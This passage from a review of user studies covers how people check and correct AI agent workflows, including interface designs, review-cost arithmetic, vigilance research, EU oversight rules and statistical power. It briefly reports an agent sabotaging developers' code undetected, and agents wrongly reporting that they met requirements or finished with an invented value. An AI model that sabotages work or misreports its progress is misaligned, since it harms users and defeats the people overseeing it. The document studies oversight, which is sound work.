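The intervals are wide because the study had only 12 participants, and some rows use only part of their judgements, such as the time comparison, which uses 13 per interface. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for time includes zero, so the interface may not have made people faster, and the interval for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero.

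The confidence ratings are still worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. If this pattern holds in larger studies, the checklist makes people's trust less well calibrated.

The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the checklist and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account of what it had done, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. One participant complained that the display seemed "100% confident". In a real product, software would have to write the checklist, and it could add its own mistakes or leave out an important assumption. The study therefore does not show how well an automatic version would work.

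Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the museum example, they would have confirmed that 400 − 270 = 130. Two of the four wrong answers were wrong because they left something out. In one, the agent named only one of the three Apple directors who fitted the question. In the other, it reported that no film met the conditions when one did. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

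A study of a different interface had similar results. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and opens them live, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. Fourteen people, half of them from outside computing and engineering, checked eight answers, including one to a question about annual passes to a children's museum, and corrected any they thought were wrong.

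When people got the answer right, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary chat display that had source links. They corrected 68% of the wrong answers with HANSEL and 61% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants accepted the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions.

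Lower trust doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface that shows the claims in an answer about research papers next to the evidence for them. People trusted the model less when they used the interface, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model's answers.

### Business users who checked an AI's data analysis

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people who resemble the likely users of a visual workflow editor. Their first survey had ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. All ten used marketing data to make decisions at least once a month.

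Each person reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an invented television company, and every analysis had at least one flaw. A language model had written and run the code, but participants saw only a plain-language account of the method and results. The researchers corrected these accounts where necessary to match the code.

Survey participants had good reasons to be careful. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants had to restate the method in their own words. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but did not reliably find any particular flaw. Everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

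| Task for the AI | Flaw in its analysis | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | A minority |
| Find the mix of spending and prices that maximises sales | It never considered going beyond past levels | Nobody |
| Add new factors that help predict sales | It left out useful ones | Nobody |

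Knowing the subject was evidently not enough to judge the answer. Marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales, and no one needs statistics to ask whether a company could spend more on advertising than it did last year, but participants had trouble applying what they knew to an unfamiliar method. They also noticed visible mistakes more often than missing elements.

This casts doubt on the idea that people who know a task can supervise agents without knowing how to program. The parent has an easier job because a ticket price is simpler to check than a sales model, but a business user who automates reports may face this difficulty.

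The survey included no sound analyses, so it does not show how often people would reject one. Some participants raised mistaken objections; one, for example, thought that more of the data should be used to test a model than to train it.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried two remedies with 18 new people. They split each explanation into clearly separated steps, and for half the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step, such as a different type of model.

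Separate steps helped most with the pricing flaw, which eight of nine people noticed, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the explanation also listed alternatives, only four of nine noticed it. Many of the alternatives were technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though usually not ones related to the alternatives. Perhaps the lists made them think harder. Comparisons between the two surveys are rough because the second also used newly generated analyses.

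Participants often wanted charts and concrete figures instead of descriptions of statistical methods. One marketing manager asked for summary points and more visual reports. Such reports would be easier to read, but readers can miss an omission in a polished chart as easily as in a paragraph.

### When the standard of correctness changes

The second and third studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used questions with a known answer. Everyday tasks often have less clear answers. For example, aquarium prices varied from day to day, and of the three people who noticed the estimated youth price, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. All three are reasonable, and each gives a different saving.

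People also changed their minds after seeing results. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". Others added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format once the list was finished.

People who grade a model's outputs revise their criteria as they go, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. They may then need to regrade the outputs they have already checked. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the question of whether people are discovering what they want or just reacting to the outputs they see.

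In the museum pass example, the parent may see the answer and realise that the family only goes at weekends, when tickets cost more. They forgot to mention this real requirement, so the workflow should run again with weekend prices. But if they learn that the child price was a guess and decide that a guess will do, they may be lowering the standard to fit the answer. To check, they can ask themselves whether, before the run, they would have accepted a guess.

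### A procedure for checking an answer

These findings suggest four checks. None of the studies tested them together.

1. List the requirements before reading the answer, as in a plan review. Mark each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. If the software supplies its own ticks, treat them as the agent's claims until you have seen the evidence.

2. Bring the assumptions into view, including any that the agent made after the plan was approved. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the agent consistently assumed the family lived in Washington State for the children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it assumed the opposite. An agent's list of assumptions may also be incomplete, and two participants were rightly suspicious when it was very short.

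3. Test one fact against an outside source. Choose one that would change the answer a lot and that the agent may have got wrong. The saving is 4 × (2a + c) − (2A + C), where a and c are the adult and child day prices, and A and C are the pass prices. An error of 10 in the adult day price changes the saving by 80. The same error changes it by 40 in the child day price, 20 in the adult pass and 10 in the child pass. The day prices therefore matter most, and the child price is the more doubtful of the two because the agent estimated it. The parent should look it up on the museum's own price list.

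The source is a better guide than the AI's explanation of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had supposedly taken from science articles. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as those who had the whole article, and they were faster. Those who saw an AI-written explanation were also fast but missed more errors. For complicated answers, the whole article may still be the safer choice.

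4. Look for what the agent did not find. This is the check people are most likely to skip. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether an AI's reasoning about a moral situation contained an error. They flagged 69% of the arguments with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of the sound ones.

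For the museum, the parent can ask which prices the agent could not find, whether it opened the official site, and whether it overlooked a family ticket or a discount. If the answer depends on a price that nobody can confirm, the parent should treat the saving as unknown. Participants in the second study could give that answer, but those in the third had to choose between "yes" and "no".

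## Deciding when a person should review

Checking the museum answer properly takes the parent several minutes. That is reasonable for a question they ask once a year, but not for each of the 200 invoices a business user's workflow handles in a day. The business user has to choose which runs and steps to check. That choice depends on how often the workflow is wrong, how serious an error would be, how likely a person is to catch it, and what role the person has in the interface.

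### What each role requires

The interfaces described so far give people four jobs, and one person may do all of them in an afternoon.

| Role | What the person does | What they need to know | What they need to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the workflow | Draws, describes or demonstrates the task | How to do the task by hand, including unusual cases | A requirement or exception that nobody has written down |
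| Editor of steps | Corrects a plan, an instruction or a value | What the step should produce and which later steps use it | A wrong value or a missing input |
| Approver of actions | Allows or blocks a payment, an email or a booking | What the action will do and whether anyone can reverse it | A difference between this action and the one they wanted |
| Supervisor of several runs | Divides attention among workflows running at once | What each run is for and roughly how long it should take | Which run needs help, even if it seems to be going well |

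Approvers often have the least information. If the parent has to approve a payment of 270 for annual passes in the museum workflow, the amount and recipient are correct. But the reason for buying the passes is a saving that the agent calculated from an invented price, and the approval button doesn't show that. An editor who has just opened node 1 is better able to object. This is part of Sabouri and colleagues' argument for having people take part in decisions as the agent makes them.

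### Supervising several runs at once

The best recent evidence on the supervisor's job comes from software development, so it may not carry over to people who don't program. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, first interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents side by side, usually three. They had to plan the work, stop agents from interfering with one another, keep notes, watch progress and decide which agent to deal with first. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle waiting for an answer.

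ParallelPilot shows which tasks depend on each other, keeps a log of each agent's work and displays every agent's status on a dashboard. A card blinks when an agent needs attention. In August 2026, 16 developers used it for one project and their ordinary coding assistant for another. Each project had six small jobs, called tickets, and a 20-minute limit.

| Average per person | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Significant difference? |
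|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

Participants finished more work and knew sooner when an agent needed them, but did not feel much better able to correct the agent. The researchers counted a ticket as complete if the code contained a matching change. Participants did not have to review the code, so the 5.69 figure measures how much work they finished, not whether it was correct. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary assistant. One participant admitted to "not thinking as hard" with the dashboard.

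The dashboard flags an agent that has stalled, hit an error, asked a question or reported that it has finished. A museum workflow that invents a child ticket price only reports that it has finished, just as a correct run would. Someone supervising ten workflows through such signals would quickly learn which ones had stopped, but not which ones had finished with wrong results.

### When a review pays for itself

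A simple rule helps with the choice. A review is worth doing when:

error probability × chance of catching and fixing the error × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose, for illustration, that a workflow is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer catches and fixes half of the errors, and a review takes 5 minutes.

- If an error would cost 60 minutes to put right later, a review saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average. That is less than the 5 minutes it takes, so the review isn't worth it.
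- If an error would cost 600 minutes, a review saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 600 = 30 minutes on average, and is well worth it.

Review breaks even at a loss of 100 minutes. A quicker check lowers that threshold. If the node displays "child 20, estimated" and the parent needs only one minute to look up the price, the review is worth doing even when the loss is 60 minutes. An interface can therefore be useful without helping people catch more errors, provided it makes them faster and no more careless.

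The middle term in the rule should be the rate at which people both find and repair faults. In the ComfyUI study by Ma and colleagues, people located far more faults than they could repair.

A reviewer may "correct" something that was right, as many people did when they edited good plans in the Plan-Then-Execute experiment. The rule so far ignores this harm. The expected loss from it is the probability that the output was good × the chance that the reviewer spoils it × the loss that follows. The table subtracts this from the expected saving. The numbers are still invented, and either kind of mistake loses 600 minutes.

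| Chance of spoiling a good output | Saved by catching errors | Lost by spoiling good output | Net saving before the 5-minute cost | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 min | 0 min | 30 min | Yes |
| 3% | 30 min | 16.2 min | 13.8 min | Yes |
| 5% | 30 min | 27 min | 3 min | No |

A reviewer who spoils one good output in 20 cancels nearly all the benefit of review, because there are nine good outputs for every bad one. This is a reason for reviews to end in a question or a second check before anyone changes the output.

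Few people know these probabilities for their own workflow, but rough guesses are often enough because losses vary far more than the other terms. A payment to the wrong supplier can cost a hundred times as much as a wrong figure in a family budget. The test cases recommended earlier also provide a first estimate of the error rate.

### People as participants in the workflow

In most systems, people review a workflow from outside, through a pause or an approval button. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead includes people as nodes in the graph, with their own responsibilities, permissions and connections to the agents. In the museum workflow, a node called "parent supplies the child price" could sit between nodes 1 and 3 and receive only the question that the parent can answer.

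People in these workflows can clarify a task by supplying missing information before an agent commits to a course of action, give feedback to correct something it has produced, and control it by allowing or blocking an action. The researchers tested these three kinds of involvement on 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 simulated the human participants, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current models.

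Across five models, working with a simulated partner raised the average success rate by 8.4 percentage points over agents working alone. Part of that gain has little to do with oversight, because the simulated customer in the customer-service tasks held information that the agent needed. The comparison is fairer for coding and research, where the agent had the goal from the start. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 39% to 52% in coding and from 13% to 67% in research.

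The next table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1's solo failures that turned into successes with each kind of help.

| Difficulty in the task | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person knows facts that the agent lacks | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| There is an unstated requirement | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people want different things | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
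| The work needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| The goal changes partway through | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

Some of these groups are small (only 18 tasks had a changing goal), so minor differences mean little. Still, it makes sense that a question beforehand works best when something is unstated, and a correction afterwards works best when the output needs improving. Having all three options available beat the best single option only when the goal changed.

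Another 35 tasks included actions that needed a person's permission. With control alone, no agent took such an action without permission, while agents limited to clarification or feedback stayed within the rules only 51 to 54% of the time. But this measure counts any approved action as safe, so it doesn't show whether people approve the right actions.

Wu and colleagues also tested having the person volunteer information at a fixed point instead of mostly waiting for the agent to ask. Of the 65 coding and research tasks that had failed under the more equal partnership, 27 (about 42%) now succeeded, while 13 of the 80 that had succeeded (about 16%) now failed. The totals of 65 and 80 are implied by the published success rates. The researchers attribute the new failures to input that came too early, repeated what the agent already had or distracted it. Each task ran only once in each condition,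 so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

At those rates, stepping in helps overall only if the agent fails on more than about 28% of tasks. If it failed on 10 tasks out of 100, stepping in would rescue about 4 of them and break about 15 of the other 90. A stronger agent would probably be harder to distract, so this is an illustration and not a forecast, but it shows how a habit of always adding something can start to do more harm than good as models improve.

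### Why rarer errors are harder to notice

Better models also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals on their screens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour.

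Rarity also makes people miss things, however long they have been on the job. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and stopped searching too soon.

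A person who reviews an agent with a 1% error rate learns the same lesson, because pressing "approve" without reading is right 99 times in 100 and nothing on the screen reveals the exception. An agent's output differs from a luggage scan in many ways, but evidence from coding points in the same direction. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent sabotaged the work of more than 100 developers, and 94% failed to detect it. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The decline in checking during the AMBIPOM sessions may have a similar cause, though fatigue also contributed.

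When errors are rarer, a review has fewer to catch, and the reviewer may also catch a smaller share of them. In the illustrative case, an error rate of 10% made a 5-minute review worthwhile if an error would lose more than 100 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1%, that threshold rises to 1,000 minutes. If the reviewer's catch rate also drops from 50% to 25%, the threshold rises to 2,000 minutes, and reading every ordinary output wastes time.

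Even with a 1% error rate, a workflow that processes 200 invoices a day gets about two wrong each day. People also tend to give better models larger jobs, in which a mistake does more harm. The person's work therefore shifts from reading everything to choosing what to read. Payments, values marked as estimates and cases unlike any the workflow has handled before are good candidates for review.

Errors may not be rare in harder work. In the Pista study, people and the agent together left about half of the spreadsheet requirements unmet. A model that needs little review on an easy workflow may need more on a hard one.

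To partly address the problem of rare targets, airport scanners occasionally insert the image of a fictitious weapon into a real scan, so that staff see more targets and learn at once whether they caught them. A workflow platform could similarly plant a wrong value, as long as it removed the value before anyone used the output. None of the workflow studies described here tried this.

### When people and AI do better together

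Adding a person to an AI system does not automatically make it perform better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
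| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

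People usually did better with the AI's help, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Creative tasks also showed a gain, but it was not statistically significant.

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the difference. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Many designers add explanations and confidence scores to help with that judgement, but these had no significant effect on average.

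These experiments predate agent workflows, and in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. In a workflow, we can compare the person and the agent at each step. The parent knows the child price better than the agent does, but is no better at multiplying it by four. On this reasoning, the parent should be responsible for node 1 and leave node 3 to the agent, even if the agent is better at the task as a whole. This idea is plausible but barely tested. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

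In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think the overall result is too pessimistic. In an analysis updated in August 2026, they re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers told participants the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

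The human-AI combination did slightly better than the stronger partner with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse without it (g = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Most of these estimates are uncertain, and no study had compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference may have another cause. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

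If they are right, a person reviewing a workflow needs to learn afterwards whether each decision was correct. The parent learns this at the ticket desk, where the real child price is on the wall. An office worker who approves invoices may never hear about the wrong ones unless someone sends the corrections back.

### What EU law requires for human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. A recruiter's workflow for sorting CVs would probably count, but a family's museum workflow would not.

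The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
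- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

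A stop button and an override are easy to provide and easy for an inspector to confirm. Users' awareness that they may rely too much on a system is a weaker safeguard. In Virk and Liu's first survey, business users received a warning with every task and still missed serious flaws.

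## How much the user studies can show

Most of the evidence on how people correct agent workflows comes from studies of 8 to 24 people, many of them students or employees of technology companies. These studies are good for learning how people use an interface and where they get stuck, but much worse for measuring whether one interface leads to fewer errors than another. They barely address whether someone who can't program can repair a workflow.

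### Who took part and what they did

These seven studies bear most directly on that question.

| Study | Participants | Could they program? | Compared with | Models | Objective measures | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three studies | 12 in each, staff of a large technology firm | Not reported; all knew something about agents | Study 1: nothing; study 2: three summaries with each other; study 3: the ordinary trace | GPT-4o in study 2, GPT-5 in study 3 | Correct results or judgements, time | Ran and corrected tasks in study 1; only judged answers in studies 2 and 3 |
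| He and colleagues, AMBIPOM | 13, staff of an industry research laboratory | Not reported; all used language models at least daily | The same tool with fewer ways to edit | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Correct answers, plan completeness, time | Edited a graph of several agents |
| Wang and colleagues, XAgen | 8 colleagues | Not reported; 4 had extensive experience developing AI systems, 1 had none | Raw logs and a monitoring dashboard | Not named in the main text | None | Edited the settings of several agents |
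| Chen and colleagues, MUSE | 15 from many academic fields, in groups of 5 | Not reported; 6 counted as experts | Raw logs; layered summaries | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Correct prediction models, time, warnings resolved | Corrected a data-science agent |
| Sabouri and colleagues, Pista | 12 graduate students and 4 finance professionals | Not reported | The same agent without Pista's features | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Requirements met, issues detected, prompts | Corrected a spreadsheet agent |
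| Li and colleagues, Alloy | 12, aged 20 to 24 | Not reported | Drawing by hand; prompting one agent | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | None; success meant that the participant was satisfied | Built and edited a graph of several agents |
| He, Demartini and Gadiraju, Plan-Then-Execute | 248, recruited online | Not reported | Involvement in the plan, the run, both or neither | GPT-3.5-turbo | Correct runs, plan quality | Edited a plan and corrected an agent's actions |

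None of the seven teams reported recruiting people who can't program. Alloy comes closest to a non-programmer's situation, because its twelve participants built and edited graphs for everyday web tasks. One of them wanted to build agents but lacked the knowledge, and it is unclear whether the other eleven could code.

Other researchers did recruit non-programmers, but gave them different tasks. Conrardy and colleagues had laypeople adapt a chatbot, Virk and Liu had business users judge data analyses, and half of the mapmakers studied by Ziegler and colleagues had little or no coding experience. An and colleagues had people without AI expertise build workflows, but did not check whether the workflows were correct. So none of these studies measured how well non-programmers correct a faulty multi-agent workflow.

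### What a study of 12 people can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a real one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In a within-subjects study, the number of people they need is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 2

Here d is the paired effect, the average change from one interface to the other divided by the standard deviation of people's individual changes. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The extra 2 allows for uncertainty in estimating the spread from a small sample.

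A study with 12 people has at least 80% power only if the effect size d is about 0.9 or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.18, the estimate for accuracy in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, with the same power would take about 244 people (7.84 / 0.0324 + 2). Similar calculations give the smallest effect that other designs can reliably detect.

| Design | Smallest effect with 80% power |
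|---|---|
| 8 people who use both interfaces, as with XAgen | 1.2 |
| 12 people who use both | 0.9 |
| 16 people who use both, as with Pista | 0.75 |
| Two separate groups of 5, as with MUSE | 2.0 |
| Two separate groups of 62, about the size of those in Plan-Then-Execute | 0.5 |

A standardized effect of 0.8 already counts as large, so most of these studies could reliably detect only very large effects. If the true effect on accuracy is 0.18, a study of 12 people will find a significant difference only about 9% of the time. Any significant result will also overstate the effect, because with 12 people it has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, more than three times the true effect.

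The interval around that 0.18 is wide enough to include a harm as well as a large benefit, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that two interfaces are equally good. To establish that they are practically equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they are willing to ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.2 in either direction, that would take well over 200 people.

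Some researchers took their studies' low statistical power into account. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledged it and reported effect sizes with intervals. In the AMBIPOM study, He and colleagues reported averages instead of relying on significance tests.

When a study runs many tests, some differences can look significant by chance. Li and colleagues reported at least eight comparisons between Alloy and the prompted agent on the two harder tasks. Four were significant at the 5% level, and the smallest p-value was 0.015. None of the four would pass a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment that divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.006 for eight tests.

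### Effect sizes with different denominators

The figure of 244 people depends on what the 0.18 was divided by. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues divided the average difference by the average standard deviation of the scores with each interface, a measure called d_av. The power formula needs the standard deviation of each person's change. The two are related by:

d = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

In this formula, r is the correlation between people's scores with the two interfaces. It is high if the people who do well with one also do well with the other.

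| Correlation r | Paired effect when d_av is 0.18 | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 486 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 244 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 99 |

The spread also depends on whether a score is a single judgement or a person's average. The published standard deviations for accuracy, 45 and 42 percentage points, describe single judgements. Dividing the gain of about 4 points by those would give an effect size of 0.10. The reported 0.18 implies a spread of about 22 points, so the researchers probably averaged each person's four judgements first. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 22 points when people judge four answers each. Having each person judge more answers would reduce this noise, so a study can gain statistical power without recruiting more people.

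### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Researchers need to measure separately the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. With the hit rate alone, they can't distinguish someone who recognizes every error from someone who rejects every output.

The five reviewers in this table are invented. Each judges 10 wrong outputs and 10 correct ones. The last column applies each reviewer's rates to 100 outputs, of which only 10 are wrong.

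| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Accuracy when half are wrong | Accuracy when 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% | 90% |
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Trusting | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 80% | 96% |
| Balanced | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Suspicious | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% | 64% |

The trusting, balanced and suspicious reviewers all score 80% in the study, but they would make different mistakes in ordinary work. In 100 ordinary outputs, 10 of them with errors, the trusting reviewer would miss 4 of the errors, while the suspicious one would catch all 10 but also reject 36 good outputs. When errors are this rare, someone who approves everything without looking would score higher on accuracy than the balanced reviewer.

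Several of the published results don't give both the rate at which people accept faulty work and the rate at which they reject sound work. Every plan in the AIPOM pilot was faulty, so a person who rejected everything would have matched the perfect score for graph editing, in which no faulty plan was accepted. Virk and Liu's first survey likewise contained no sound analyses.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju included both kinds of plan. Participants who could not edit plans had a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 13% each. Together, the two rates show that these participants could not tell the two kinds apart, which the hit rate alone would not show.

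When participants can edit a workflow as well as judge it, researchers also need to count how many faults participants repair and how many working steps they break.

### How the studies differ from ordinary use

Colleagues may rate a tool generously when its makers are in the room, which would inflate ratings more than accuracy. Their technical background could skew the results in either direction, because they can probably repair more than laypeople can but may benefit less from a readable display. If Chen et al. had recruited only experts for the MUSE study, they would have found that the display had no effect on success, because the experts succeeded with every display.

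Most participants were also using the interface for the first time. Alloy's users had a five-minute overview and a ten-minute tutorial. XAgen's users had 20 minutes per session, which Wang and colleagues say was too short to refine a workflow fully. They think this partly explains why people gave the feedback feature the lowest ratings. People might benefit more from these tools with more practice.

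People may check more carefully in a study than they would at home. Many participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

The choice of comparison also limits what a study can show. Sabouri and colleagues removed all of Pista's features at once, so their results can't show which ones helped. In the Alloy study, the prompted version had one agent and the other versions could have several, so differences in the results could come from the way people gave instructions or from the number of agents. The AMBIPOM comparison is cleaner because both versions had a similar interface and differed mainly in their editing tools. Wang and colleagues plan to test XAgen again with its features removed one at a time.

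Some of the displays were also better than a product could easily provide. Besides writing their summaries and checklists by hand, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took new screenshots for the second study when the agent had captured a page before it loaded. They changed the scoring during that study, after realising that "insufficient information" was a reasonable answer to some questions. One researcher identified those questions before the analysis, which is better than doing so afterwards but still leaves room for judgement.

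Planted faults can be too easy for people to spot, as they can be for automatic judges. Wang and colleagues set up one XAgen workflow to produce a webpage without its styling, and another to produce a table of research papers with only authors, years and links. Anyone can see that these outputs are poor, which isn't true of a fault like a child price of 20 that looks fine.

The ChainBuddy study showed that ratings are a weak substitute for measured accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues note that no established objective measure exists for how well a person can steer an agent, so they relied largely on what people reported about their own control.

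Objective scores can also be lenient. In the AMBIPOM study, He and colleagues accepted a distance or an average number of chapters if it was within 10% of the reference answer. They accepted an average tuition fee if it looked reasonable, somewhere in the tens of thousands of dollars. Under the 10% rule, the museum workflow's total of 400 would pass, even though the correct total is 440.

All of the models in these studies are now behind the best available. The accuracy figures will go out of date fastest because they depend on how often the agent fails. In the MUSE study, the weaker of the two Claude models triggered 27% more warnings than the stronger one. People's tendency to accept a plausible answer probably changes more slowly, but that is a guess until someone repeats the older studies with newer models.

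### A study that would answer the question

A decisive study would recruit people who have never written code but know the task well, such as office staff who process invoices. A short test, such as predicting what a three-line program prints, would screen participants better than asking them how technical they are.

Participants would check both correct and faulty runs. The researchers could collect faulty runs that agents had produced on their own and have someone who knows the task establish the right answers. They could then plant a few faults of kinds not found in the collection, such as a missing arrow.

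A study could have each participant use both a chat window and an editable graph. Both would run on the same model and provide the same trace and explanations, so that better results with the graph couldn't be due simply to people having more information. A third version would show people the graph but let them correct the workflow only by typing, to separate the benefit of seeing the workflow from the benefit of editing it directly.

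For each run, participants would accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, they would identify the faulty step and repair it. The researchers would then run the repaired workflow several times on new inputs, including ones that the original workflow had handled correctly. For example, a repair to the museum workflow would have to work for another museum with no listed child price and still work for the zoo where children enter free. The grader would not know which interface the participant had used.

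About 40 people would be enough for such a study to detect a 10-point improvement in the hit rate, the share of faulty runs a person catches, and about 150 would be enough for a 5-point improvement. These estimates assume that each person judges 20 faulty and 20 correct runs with each of the two main interfaces, and catches about 55% of the faulty ones. Chance alone would then give the difference between a person's two hit rates a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The estimates also assume that the graph helps some people more than others, with a standard deviation of 15 points, which brings the total standard deviation to about 22 points.

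The 80 runs would take more than five hours at four minutes each, not counting repairs. The researchers would have to spread them over several sessions, which they should do anyway to see whether people get better with practice or stop checking. In an extra session, they could make only one run in ten faulty, without telling participants, and measure how many errors people still catch once they expect correct answers.
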